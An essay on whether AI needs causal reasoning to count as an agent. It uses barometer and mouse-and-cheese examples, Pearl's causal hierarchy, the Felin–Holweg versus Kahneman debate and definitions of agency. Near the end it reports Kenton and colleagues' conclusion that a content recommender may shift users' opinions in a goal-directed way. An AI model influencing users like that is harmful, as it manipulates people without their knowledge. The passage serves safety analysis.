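# Causal reasoning, pattern extrapolation and agency: does an AI need causal understanding to be an agent?

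## Extrapolating patterns, reasoning about causes, and acting

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn by pattern extrapolation, which means they predict or choose by continuing regularities found in past data. People often seem to use a causal model instead, a representation of what causes what, to work out what would follow if they changed something. Researchers disagree about whether a system must be able to reason this way to count as an agent, which loosely means a system that acts in pursuit of some end. In one version of this disagreement, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman expresses confidence in machine judgement, while the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg defend human theorising. The disagreement rests on the difference between predicting an event and bringing it about, which a household barometer can illustrate.

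### The barometer

Low air pressure both makes a barometer's needle fall and brings storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) credits this example to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who used it in 1969 to show that one event can reliably precede another without causing it.

Suppose a household logs its barometer and the weather for 80 days. On 30 of those days, the pressure drops and the needle drops with it. A storm follows on 24 of those 30 days. On the other 50 days, the needle stays high and no storm comes. The base rate of storms is 24 out of 80, or 0.3. On days with a low needle, the rate is 24 out of 30, written P(storm | needle low) = 0.8, where the bar means "given that".

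Now someone opens the case and pushes the needle down with a finger. This doesn't change the air outside, so the chance of a storm is still 0.3. We write this as P(storm | do(needle = low)) = 0.3. The "do" marks an intervention, which means that someone sets the variable from outside rather than just observing its value.

We can also evaluate counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened had something been different. If the needle fell yesterday and a storm came, the storm would still have come had someone held the needle up. We know from the storm that yesterday was one of the 24 days with low pressure and bad weather, and holding the needle changes neither, so the probability of a storm is 1.

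| Level | Question about the barometer | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The needle reads low. Will there be a storm? | 0.8 |
| Doing | I push the needle low. Will there be a storm? | 0.3 |
| Imagining | The needle fell and a storm came. Would it have come had I held the needle high? | 1 |

The levels come from *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), who calls them association, intervention and counterfactuals. His central claim is that answering a question at one level takes information from that level or a higher one. A shop cannot predict from sales records alone what will happen if it doubles its price, because customers will react to the new price, and past high prices arose in market conditions that may not return. Experiments don't settle counterfactuals either, because nobody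 can go back and withhold a drug from the patients who received it. Courts routinely ask counterfactual questions, such as whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had not been speeding. The psychologist Tobias Gerstenberg, in Stanford HAI's *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), argues that ordinary people judge causes in the same way. A small child who drops things into the shopping basket clearly means to help, but to decide whether the child did help, people have to imagine the trip without the child.

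Pearl placed nearly all the machine learning of 2018 on the first, lowest level of the hierarchy, but the hierarchy does not depend on that judgment. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answers, on the first level and multi-armed bandits on the second. A multi-armed bandit is a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the rewards. It can be simpler than most supervised learners, but it reaches the second level because it learns from data about the results of its own actions.

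### Causal graphs and what "do" does to them

A causal graph draws each variable as a point and each direct causal influence as an arrow. The barometer's graph is needle ← pressure → storm. To intervene on a variable is to erase every arrow that points into it and leave the rest of the graph alone. Once a finger holds the needle, pressure no longer sets it, so the needle's position carries no news about pressure. The chance of a storm is then an average over the pressures that might obtain, weighted by how common they are:

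P(storm | do(needle = low)) = 0.8 × 30/80 + 0 × 50/80 = 0.3

Ordinary prediction weights the same two storm rates differently. If the needle fell by itself, pressure is certainly low, so the weights are 1 and 0 and the probability of a storm is 0.8.

Equations, like arrows, can represent causal relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a gas grill on which the flame equals the gas level multiplied by the igniter (1 if pressed, 0 if not), and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the gas on high and the igniter pressed, the meat comes out well done. If a cook instead makes a low flame with kerosene and a match, this is modeled by replacing the flame's equation with "flame = 1". The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays the same, because an intervention on a variable can affect only what lies downstream of it.

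Not every deliberate act counts as an intervention in this sense. If the person moving the needle first checks the air pressure and sets the needle to match, it will still predict storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this case to argue that the needle's setting must be independent of the pressure, for instance because the experimenter chose it with a randomising device. Drug trials assign patients to treatments at random for the same reason.

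Finding the right graph is harder. The household's log would look the same in a world where needles moved the air (needle → pressure → storm), however long the household kept it. In that world, though, pushing the needle down would raise the chance of a storm to 0.8. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a chain of causes, the same chain reversed and a common cause with two effects all leave the same pattern of correlations among three variables. But two causes of a single effect leave a different pattern, which many algorithms search for. And if the order of events in time is known and there are no hidden common causes, then under some further technical conditions the correlations determine a single graph.

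### When prediction fails an actor

Suppose a program learns only to predict, using a log of barometer readings and storms, and then chooses each morning whether to move the barometer's needle. In the log, no storm has ever followed a high reading. If the program picks the action with the best forecast, it will push the needle up every day, and storms will still arrive at the usual rate.

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) found the same error in sequence models, which include language models. In their example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box, so the opened box always contains the prize in the records a model learns from. When the model then has to choose without the expert's knowledge, it picks a box at random, treats the pick as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize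 with probability 1. The correct probability is 1/2. Like air pressure in the earlier example, the expert's knowledge drove both the choice and the outcome and is missing from the data. Treating the model's own actions as interventions, which give no evidence about where the prize was, fixes the error but requires knowing the causal structure.

More data of the same kind would not help. Song and Cai (2026), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, proved this for a case in which a hidden factor influences both the action and the result. In the simplest version, the squared error of even the best observational predictor is at least (γμ)², however large the dataset, where γ is the strength of the hidden factor's influence on the result and μ is how far that factor's expected value shifts when someone takes the action deliberately. In the barometer example, a longer log would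 make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but bring it no closer to 0.3. When one part of a system feeds another, the error can grow, shrink or cancel out.

All of this depends on something being hidden from the predictor. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, points out that if a predictor is given the full state of the system and the action, and nothing unobserved drives both the action and the outcome, then observing and intervening give the same answer. An ordinary predictor can then learn what its actions do, provided the data cover enough actions and states. If the household had moved the needle at random on some days and recorded when it did so, it could have estimated both figures, 0.3 and 0.8, from its log.

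In such cases, a causal graph helps with new combinations of changes. Madapathi tested this in small simulated systems by measuring how often a planner chose unsafe actions, on a scale where 0 matches a planner with the true model and 1 matches a planner that predicts no change. On actions that changed two variables at once, which never occurred in training, the planner with a learned causal graph scored 0.18 and its best rival scored 0.28. On familiar one-variable actions in the same systems, the scores were 0.25 and 0.31, a difference within the noise. The advantage also vanished when the program had to discover which variables to put in the graph. So there is evidence that causal structure helps, but only under some conditions. Madapathi also withdrew an earlier claim of a 36-fold safety gain because the test behind it had only measured extrapolation to unfamiliar values.

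### Policies, world models, shifts and regret

A policy is a rule, learned or given, that maps what a system observes to what it does, such as "close the shutters when the needle is low". A world model predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and an action. For example, it might predict whether the house will be dry tonight if pressure is falling and the shutters are closed.

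The shutter rule is also a heuristic in the psychologist's sense, a shortcut that ignores some of the available information. Computer scientists use the word in a different but overlapping sense, for an estimate that guides a search. For example, a chess program's rough score for a position lets the program drop poor lines early.

A distribution shift is a change in the conditions that produce the data, after which old patterns may no longer hold. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already had some treatment. The paper treats such shifts as interventions on the process that generates the data. It notes that some shifts, such as a change in which cases get into the sample, don't fit that description naturally.

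Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best possible one. Suppose closing the shutters means a loss of 1 a day and a storm through open shutters means a loss of 5. While the barometer works, the household's rule loses 30 over the 80 days, or 0.375 a day, and no rule does better, so its regret is zero. Then the needle jams at "high". The rule now leaves the shutters open every day and loses 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 a day on average. Without a working barometer, the best policy is to close them every day, which loses 1 a day. The rule hasn't changed, but its regret has risen from 0 to 0.5 a day. Someone with the causal graph who heard about the jam could work out the new policy before the next storm.

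### Three things "causal understanding" can mean

Much of the disagreement about AI and causes comes from people using one phrase for abilities of very different strength.

The weakest is sensitivity to consequences: the system would act differently if its actions had different effects. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on this. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water fails the test, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A mouse that runs right because the cheese is usually there passes if it would run left after learning that the cheese had moved. A thermostat fails, because it would still switch on in a cold room even if someone had converted the heater into a cooler. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) excludes thermostats for the same reason. Kenton and colleagues add that the thermostat together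 with its designers would pass, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler.

The middle sense is an implicit causal model, where an outsider can recover facts about causes from a system's behaviour or internals, whether or not the system reasons with them. Suppose a shutter controller has a dial on which the owner enters what has changed, and it responds to every setting with the best policy. It closes the shutters every day if the needle is jammed, whether high or low, and leaves them open if pressure is held high all season. Someone who worked through the settings could infer that storms depend on pressure and not on the needle, even if the controller contained only a lookup table. Richens and Everitt call such a policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, and they distinguish it from explicitly reasoning with one.

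Explicit causal reasoning is the strongest sense of causal understanding. The system uses a causal model to work out what to do, including in cases it has never met. For example, a person who knows that air pressure affects both the barometer needle and the weather can tell, without trying it, that pushing the needle won't change the weather.

A system can be sensitive to the consequences of its actions without representing what causes them. Consider a small bandit program that chooses each morning between nudging the needle up, which carries no penalty, and closing the shutters, which carries a penalty of 1. It keeps a running average of recent losses for each option, usually picks the option with the lower average, and occasionally tries the other. Nudging averages 1.5 and closing averages 1, so it settles on closing the shutters. If someone then runs a cable from the needle to the shutters,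 so that nudging the needle closes them without a penalty, the average for nudging drops towards zero and the program switches. This sensitivity lets it avoid the mistake of the program that learned only from the log. But it stores only two averages, neither of which refers to air pressure, and after a move to a house in the mountains they wouldn't help until the program had run new trials.

### Why it matters

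Which of these abilities a system has matters partly because people hold tools and decision makers to different standards. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats causal impact as one measure of a system's agency and proposes grading it from 0 to 1, from systems that can barely affect their surroundings to systems that can reshape them. A system could score high on this scale without any explicit causal reasoning, because the scale measures what the system can change. Kenton and colleagues are concerned about safety, since a system that competently pursues a goal may keep pursuing it in situations its designers never anticipated.

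The other reason is trust when conditions change, and acting on a prediction changes conditions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to every patient and wants to treat fewer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only patients with good forecasts, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who would have gained most lose the treatment and die sooner, as the model predicted. This widens the survival gap between the two groups, so a routine check after deployment would show that the model separates good prognoses from bad ones at least as well as before.

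## The dispute over whether prediction from past data can make an agent

In 2018 Daniel Kahneman remarked that we should replace people with algorithms "whenever possible". He saw no reason to set limits on what AI could do, and he found it hard to imagine that anything would remain that only humans could do, given enough data. He was comparing how well people and algorithms decide, and his remark did not address causal reasoning or agency. A machine can take over a person's decisions without being an agent, as traffic lights did when they replaced police officers directing cars at junctions.

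Felin and Holweg (2024) open *Theory Is All You Need* by quoting Kahneman and disagreeing with him. In their view, AI predicts from past data, whereas people form theories about what causes what and test them by changing something in the world. They accept that prediction works well for routine decisions but object to relying on it where the future may not resemble the past, as in founding a company or doing science.

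### What a language model can learn from text

Felin and Holweg start from the idea that minds and computers are both devices that turn inputs into outputs. The mathematician Alan Turing compared an infant's brain to a notebook with many blank sheets for education to fill, and he thought a machine could learn in a similar way. Felin and Holweg test the comparison by looking at how children and models learn language. By their estimate, the latest language models of early 2024 had trained on about 13 trillion tokens, a token being roughly a word. A child hears around 20,000 words a day, or about 36.5 million by the age of five, and at that rate would need about 1.8 million years to hear 13 trillion. The speech a child hears is also unplanned and repetitive, whereas models train on edited prose. Yet children produce sentences unlike any they have heard. Felin and Holweg conclude, following the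 linguist Noam Chomsky, that a child constructs something like a theory of the language, which extends far beyond the data.

The gap is enormous, but it only measures how much text each learner needs. A slow learner and a fast one can end up knowing the same thing, so we can't infer from the word counts whether a trained model contains a causal model or a long list of regularities. The counts also leave out most of what a child takes in. Children see and touch the things people talk about, as Felin and Holweg acknowledge, and evolution may have given them a head start.

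Felin and Holweg extend the argument from learning to knowledge. They describe language models as "translation generalized", meaning that the models rephrase what is already in their training texts. In their view, when a model's output is true, that is because true statements happened to be more common in those texts. They ask the reader to imagine a language model in 1633 trained on everything published up to then. Its output would describe Galileo's claim that the earth goes round the sun as delusional, because centuries of astronomy put the earth at the centre. Its output would be more likely to support the astrology of Tycho Brahe, a respected astronomer whose astrological writings were popular with educated people.

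This thought experiment changes both the thinker and the evidence, since the imaginary model has only a library, whereas Galileo also had a telescope. Most human scholars who relied on the library also put the earth at the centre, so the example may show the value of making observations more than any special human gift for theory.

The claim about frequency is also dated. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe how developers now train "reasoning models", which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In one method, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a separate program checks the results, and training reinforces whatever led to a correct answer, however rare that answer was in the original texts. The journal accepted Felin and Holweg's paper in September 2024, the month OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model of this kind.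 Kempt and Lavie still consider such reasoning brittle, because the models lack common sense and contact with the world. But they think pointing to the difference between human and machine reasoning, as Felin and Holweg do, leads people to underestimate what the machines can do.

Programs can check answers only where someone can write the checker. Nobody has a program that can check whether a new company will succeed, so the criticism of frequency remains stronger in business strategy, Felin and Holweg's own field, than in mathematics.

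### Belief that runs ahead of the data

On a common view of rationality, people should believe things only as strongly as the evidence supports. Felin and Holweg call this data-belief symmetry. They call it data-belief asymmetry when a belief goes beyond the evidence or even against it. Psychologists have mostly treated such beliefs as errors, like wishful thinking or confirmation bias. Felin and Holweg argue that new knowledge depends on these beliefs, because the relevant data doesn't exist yet and someone has to believe in an idea strongly enough to produce that data.

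Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly and that the largest flying birds took off with difficulty. He concluded that a flying machine was impossible. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that most fliers are small insects and that the largest, the condor, weighs much less than a man. Human attempts were also discouraging. Otto Lilienthal, a German pioneer, died in a crash in 1896. In 1903 Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a large audience, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

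Wilbur Wright had written a few years earlier that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". He and his brother studied why earlier attempts had failed and divided the task into the problems of lift, propulsion and steering. They looked at how birds held their wings when they turned, whereas LeConte had looked at how much birds weighed. To study lift, they built a wind tunnel and measured how the force on a wing changed with its shape and angle. They found that some of Lilienthal's figures, which came from a single wing shape, overstated the lift. In Felin and Holweg's account, the brothers started with a theory and used it to choose their experiments, which then produced data that nobody had before.

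The case shows how extrapolation can fail. LeConte found a correlation between weight and flightlessness among animals, which rely on muscle power, and applied it to machines with engines. But LeConte and Newcomb were people, so the example contrasts two ways that people reason and can't by itself show that only people are capable of the better one.

It is also unclear whether the contrarian belief explains the Wrights' success, since Lilienthal and Langley believed in flight just as firmly. Felin and Holweg admit that they picked an example in which the unpopular belief turned out to be right, and that it is hard to tell in advance which such beliefs are delusions. In a later debate, the management scholar Karim Lakhani added that the Wrights could draw on 30 years of aviation research. Their belief may therefore have been less far ahead of the data than it seemed to Newcomb.

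Another difficulty is that Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by how willing a person is to act on it, but that willingness also depends on the stakes. Suppose the evidence in 1899 justified a 2% chance of success, experiments would cost $1,000, and a working aeroplane would be worth $100,000. The expected gain is 0.02 × $100,000 − $1,000 = $1,000, so someone whose beliefs matched the evidence exactly should still have run the experiments, even while expecting them to fail.

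Their account of theory holds up better against these objections. Facts don't come labelled as evidence for or against a hypothesis, and before 1903 it wasn't obvious whether weight, feathers, flapping or wing shape mattered for flight. Felin and Holweg therefore object to the familiar sequence from data to information to prediction to decision, because it takes the data as given. The bandit program from the previous section also generates new data, but its designer chose the two options and defined what counted as a loss, whereas the Wrights had to work out for themselves what to vary and what to measure.

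### Can a predictor run experiments?

*A Review of "Theory Is All You Need"* (Hunter, 2024), an early reply, addresses both halves of the argument. On contrarian belief, Hunter asked the language model Claude 3 Sonnet whether a table is conscious, and its answer was no. When he told it to answer as a creative scientist who develops theories about unexpected phenomena, it produced the speculation that consciousness might arise from the quantum states of the table's particles. Hunter concludes that a suitable prompt can make a model's beliefs go beyond the data. This is weak evidence, because the model produced an unorthodox sentence on request and did nothing with it, whereas by Felin and Holweg's own standard a belief should show up in action.

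Hunter's better point is that an experiment is a sequence of actions, just as a text is a sequence of words, so a system that can learn to predict the next appropriate word might also learn to predict the next appropriate action. He concedes that a model with no way to act on its surroundings cannot generate new knowledge about them, but he denies that prediction itself is the obstacle. But to learn from its experiments, such a system would have to treat its own choices as interventions, as Ortega and colleagues' example of the prize and the frog showed. Hunter's proposal allows for this, but copying experimenters' actions doesn't guarantee it.

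The argument resumed at a conference in August 2025, and the participants published their positions in *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026). Felipe Csaszar, a strategy scholar at the University of Michigan, replies to Felin and Holweg that humans also learn only from past experience. This makes "backward-looking" a weaker criticism of AI. Even the Wrights' wind-tunnel measurements were in the past by the time the brothers used them to design a wing. Those measurements were more useful than LeConte's table of birds because they came from interventions, not because of their age.

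Csaszar suggests that AI could reach new ideas by searching huge numbers of combinations, by having several AI agents propose and criticise plans, or by combining language models with other kinds of reasoning and predictive models. He notes that chess programs play better than any human by combining a rough evaluation of positions with an enormous search. He also cites a study in which experienced investors, on average, rated business plans from a language model above those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. But investors' ratings are also predictions, and the plans had not yet been tried in a market. Csaszar concedes that AI has little to learn from in strategy until researchers find ways to measure whether a plan is good.

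Felin restated his case in the same debate, this time with a broader claim. In 2024 he and Holweg had limited their argument to the AI of the time and allowed that future systems might reproduce human reasoning. Felin now says that AI is backward-looking "by construction". He cites a set of language models from the University of Zurich, whose training texts stop at dates between 1913 and 1946, as a real version of the model of 1633. He says such a model can only summarise how people of its time talked about the future. The models would make a good test of this claim, but he describes no trial in which anyone asked one to solve a problem that people solved later.

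Firmer evidence comes from venture capital. In a 2025 study, Bonelli found that investors who adopted machine learning tools put more of their money into companies resembling past successes. They became better at predicting ordinary outcomes but less likely to back the unusual companies that became rare, very large successes. This is what one would expect if Felin and Holweg are right. However, these tools score companies using historical records and don't run experiments, so we can learn little from the study about a system that can.

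Lakhani accepts that language models lack causal reasoning but doubts that this matters much in practice, since executives rarely use pure causal logic either. He says the fair comparison is with a fallible expert, and cites a study in which experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities. His argument is a good reason to use AI where it makes fewer mistakes than people do. It supports Kahneman's remark but does not answer Felin and Holweg, who are concerned with cases where nobody can count the mistakes in advance.

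### Novelty, causes and agency

The debate conflates three claims: that AI cannot produce anything new, that it cannot reason about causes, and that it is not an agent. None follows from another without an extra premise.

| Inference | Premise it needs | A case against the premise |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot produce novelty, so it cannot reason about causes | Anyone who can reason about causes will produce something new | A mechanic traces a familiar fault through a familiar engine |
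| AI cannot reason about causes, so it cannot produce novelty | Useful novelty comes only from causal reasoning | Natural selection produced birds' wings without a theory of flight |
| AI cannot reason about causes, so it is not an agent | An agent must reason explicitly about causes | A mouse changes its route when it learns that the cheese has moved |

Felin and Holweg mostly argue that AI cannot produce anything new because it does not reason about causes. This assumes that novelty requires causal reasoning. Felin defends the assumption by pointing out that almost all possible combinations of ideas are useless, so a search through them needs something to pick out the promising ones, which he thinks must be a theory. But natural selection produced wings without a theory, because animals with poor wings left fewer offspring, and chess programs choose moves using a rough score. How far a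 search can get without a theory seems to depend on how much time, effort and risk each trial involves. A chess program can consider millions of bad moves without harm, but a single bad flight could kill Lilienthal, so a theory that ruled out dangerous designs would have been very valuable to him. AI systems have since proved mathematical results that no person had proved, so the conclusion about novelty is false at least where ideas are easy to check, whether or not those systems reason about causes.

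Felin and Holweg never argue that AI is not an agent. They call AI a "cognitive tool" once, in a passage about how companies might gain an advantage from it. They also don't define an agent, so they give no criteria that AI could fail to meet.

Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *Modelling AI-Human Collaboration as a Multi-Agent Adaptation*, contrast Kahneman's remark with the May 2025 version of Felin and Holweg's paper. They infer that Felin and Holweg regard AI as a tool, though they acknowledge that this is "not explicitly stated". They reply that even if AI lacks causal reasoning, it "remains agentic" as long as it adapts its search using a structure distinct from its human training. This reply rejects the premise in the last row of the table.

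The inference makes some sense because Sen and Jakkaraju use "agent" to mean something that can take strategic decisions and solve complex problems independently, as managers do. Felin and Holweg deny that AI can do this well. But a manager who makes terrible strategic decisions is still making them, so poor performance alone wouldn't make an agent a tool. Sen and Jakkaraju also say that people who see AI as a tool implicitly expect it to replace human workers, but Felin and Holweg call AI a tool and oppose that replacement.

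Adapting a search in one's own way is not sufficient for agency. A river adapts its course to the ground without human training, yet it isn't trying to reach the sea. The AI in Sen and Jakkaraju's own simulations sets each new choice by averaging its earlier ones, and it would go on doing so if those choices had different effects, so it lacks even sensitivity to consequences.

Sen and Jakkaraju's condition would exclude too much if it were necessary for agency. An apprentice who learned every method from a teacher, including how to look for new ones, is still an agent. Whether someone pursues a goal doesn't depend on where their way of searching came from. Sen and Jakkaraju are right that a lack of explicit causal reasoning doesn't settle whether a system is an agent, but their condition needs to refer to a goal, or to what the system would do if its actions had other results.

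A later version of Sen and Jakkaraju's paper drops the passage and no longer cites Felin and Holweg. Sen and Jakkaraju still call AI an agent, but they now base this on other scholars' descriptions of AI as able to make decisions independently, and on the assumption that AI can apply the same optimising procedure however large the problem becomes, whereas people resort to shortcuts. That assumption is about computing power and doesn't supply the missing reference to a goal, since a pocket calculator also applies its procedure to long numbers as reliably as to short ones.

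### Who should decide

Felin's more recent talk abstract, *AI and Actor-Specific Decisions*, is closer to the question of agency. It lists four features of decisions that people should not delegate to AI: they are forward-looking, particular to one individual, dependent on reasoning, and experimental. Felin argues that such decisions require the first-person point of view of whoever has to make them, and that AI has only a third-person view because it learns from populations and generalises across many cases.

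This is a reason to deny AI the role of decision maker that doesn't depend on causal reasoning. It applies better to a language model trained on text by millions of people than to AI in general. The bandit program with the shutters, for example, learns only from its own household's losses, so its two averages don't describe a population. If Felin means that a decision maker must have a stake in the outcome or a perspective of its own, neither learning from a single case nor learning to reason about causes would be enough.

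The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, who also took part in the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, makes a similar recommendation for different reasons. She thinks language models are weaker than people at causal reasoning that has to carry over to new settings, and she would treat them as "plug-in tools" under expert supervision. This is partly because a firm works out its goals while it plans, and only its people can confirm that a plan still reflects those goals. That reason would apply even to an AI with perfect knowledge of causes, just as a new chief executive who understood the market completely could still pursue something the owners didn't want.

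Organisations may delegate decisions to AI before anyone settles whether it understands causes. Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in an introductory essay also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, distinguish the kind of causal reasoning a task demands from the discretion an organisation gives AI to carry it out. They add a fourth level to Pearl's three, at which a strategist builds a new causal model to make some desired future possible. But they expect firms to delegate where they can measure performance, regardless of how the AI gets its results. On that view, a firm might let an AI set prices every hour, because it can quickly judge the results from sales figures, but leave its directors to choose which business to enter. They leave open whether AI will gain discretion by getting better at causal reasoning or by some other means.

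## What definitions of agency require

Neither Felin and Holweg nor Sen and Jakkaraju offer a workable definition of an agent. Other writers have proposed many definitions, mostly for purposes unrelated to that dispute. These vary so widely in how much a system has to understand about causes that a thermostat would meet some of them and a mouse would probably not meet others.

### Agents that need no grasp of causes

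AI researchers mostly use the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, where an agent is anything we can regard as sensing its environment and acting on it. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) describes how the textbook ranks five kinds of agent by sophistication. A thermostat is a simple reflex agent, which responds to what it senses by fixed rules. A robot vacuum cleaner that remembers where it has been is a model-based reflex agent. A robot taxi that checks possible routes until it finds one that arrives on time is goal-based, and one that scores routes for time, cost and comfort and takes the best is utility-based. The fifth kind is an agent that learns. The taxis are the first in this ranking to work out what an action would bring about, but the thermostat is an agent without doing so. By this definition, almost any AI system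 connected to the world is an agent, and so are many ordinary tools.

According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we take the intentional stance when we predict what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires, and expecting it to do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) quotes Dennett's statement that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives the example of a chess program, which we can sometimes understand better by supposing that it wants to capture our queen. Supposing that a pocket calculator wants to get its sums right adds nothing, because it doesn't keep seeking out or maintaining any state.

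This seems to make agency depend on the observer. List suggests treating a successful explanation as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. On either reading, the system needs no causal model. The program's opponent can predict an attack on the queen without knowing whether the program searches ahead or plays from memory.

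A third undemanding definition comes from work on living things. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions that even a single cell can meet. An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, it must be the source of its own actions, and it must regulate what it does by norms or goals, so that some outcomes count as failures for it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second condition with a bird, which is the source of its wingbeats, and a wall hit by a wrecking ball, which isn't the source of its fall.

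Barandiaran and colleagues were sceptical about applying their three conditions to artificial systems. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, thinks AI systems meet all three because their hardware or software separates them from their surroundings, they spend computing resources to act, and they pursue a goal such as reducing errors. But pursuing a goal isn't enough to meet the third condition, because by Longin's own account the norms have to come from the system itself, and programmers usually supply the goal of reducing errors. A program also goes on running if it keeps making errors, unlike a cell, which dies when it fails by its own norms.

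Definitions that require an agent to regulate its behaviour by success and failure require sensitivity to consequences, the weakest sense of causal understanding, only on a strict reading. A bacterium may avoid a chemical because its ancestors did better by avoiding it, and it might go on doing so if the chemical became harmless. On a looser reading, it would still be regulating its behaviour by a norm. These definitions don't require a causal model on any reading.

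### An experiment to detect agents

Kenton and colleagues turn their mouse-and-cheese example into an experiment that would detect sensitivity to consequences. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it aimed 75% of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it aims left, the chance is 0.30.

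The experimenters then change how this small world works. They might put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, which swaps the two figures. Or they might leave the cheese alone and alter the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time and has to aim left to arrive on the right. The change must last for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. If the experimenters moved the cheese once without warning, even a very clever mouse would run the wrong way, and the trial wouldn't show whether it can adapt.

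A change in behaviour isn't enough to show agency. A wooden door swells and sticks when the climate becomes wetter, so its response to a push also depends on how its surroundings work. The experimenters therefore repeat the test after cutting the link between the action and its effects, for example by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it does. If the location of the cheese no longer affects which way the mouse aims, the mouse must have been adapting because of the effects its choice would have. The door fails this test because it would swell just as much if nobody needed to go through it.

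The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants by letting it move freely but handing out cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up. A mouse that wanted cheese would then stop adjusting its aim to the ice, while one that simply liked the right-hand square would go on adjusting. The experimenters can therefore identify both the decision and the goal without assuming beforehand which is which.

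Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions and goals under strong assumptions. The experimenters must be able to alter every relevant part of the system in a way the agent can learn about, and the agent must always respond with the best available policy, which no real mouse does. The procedure can also miscount agents, treating a person and a robot assistant as one agent when they share exactly the same goal.

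The experimenters do all the causal reasoning in this experiment when they intervene, compare the results and draw the causal graph. The mouse only has to end up aiming for the side where it gets more cheese, which it could do by keeping a running average of the cheese from each side. The bandit program with the shutters would pass for the same reason.

The same holds for a more worrying example in the paper, a content recommender. To discourage it from changing users' opinions, its designers reward it for the clicks that a model of the user predicts rather than actual clicks. But if they built that model from past click data, it already reflects how recommendations change people. If people responded differently to what they saw, the model would predict different clicks, and training would produce different recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system may be influencing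 users in a goal-directed way. It could do so without representing users' opinions or the fact that it changes them.

Under this definition, therefore, whether a system is an agent depends on causal facts about it, but the system need not reason about causes itself. Researchers have proved that a system needs something like a causal model to adapt well to a wide enough range of changes, but responding in the right way to a single change can be enough to show that it is making a decision.

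### Whether training counts as part of the system

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good results, and engineers often freeze the policy when training ends. Suppose a program trained this way can steer a boat, and someone then crosses the rudder cables. The frozen program will now steer the wrong way, so it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. If the engineers had trained it with the cables crossed, it would have learned the opposite policy. The training process and the policy together therefore count as an agent, just as a thermostat and its designers do together.

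One objection is that the boat itself is the same under both verdicts. Including the process that made a thing also seems to count too many things as agents, such as a spoon, which would have a different shape if soup behaved differently. Kenton and colleagues can answer that the agent is the spoon-maker, or the spoon-maker together with the spoon. They regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This answer works less well for the boat, because nobody chose its policy. Most of the adapting happened during training, which has finished.

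MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, weaken the objection by treating adaptation as a matter of degree. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations. The researchers borrow four categories from Dennett: Darwinian agents adapt by evolution, Skinnerian agents by experience, Popperian agents by planning, and Gregorian agents by learning from others. We can then ask how quickly a system adapts, how well, and to which changes. For example, the frozen boat program adapts only when someone retrains it, while the bandit program adapts within days.

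This is better than a simple yes or no, but the answer that matters still depends on who is asking. A passenger needs to know whether the program on board will still work if the cables are crossed. A safety researcher may care more about what the training process selected for, since a frozen policy can pursue a goal very competently while conditions stay roughly the same.

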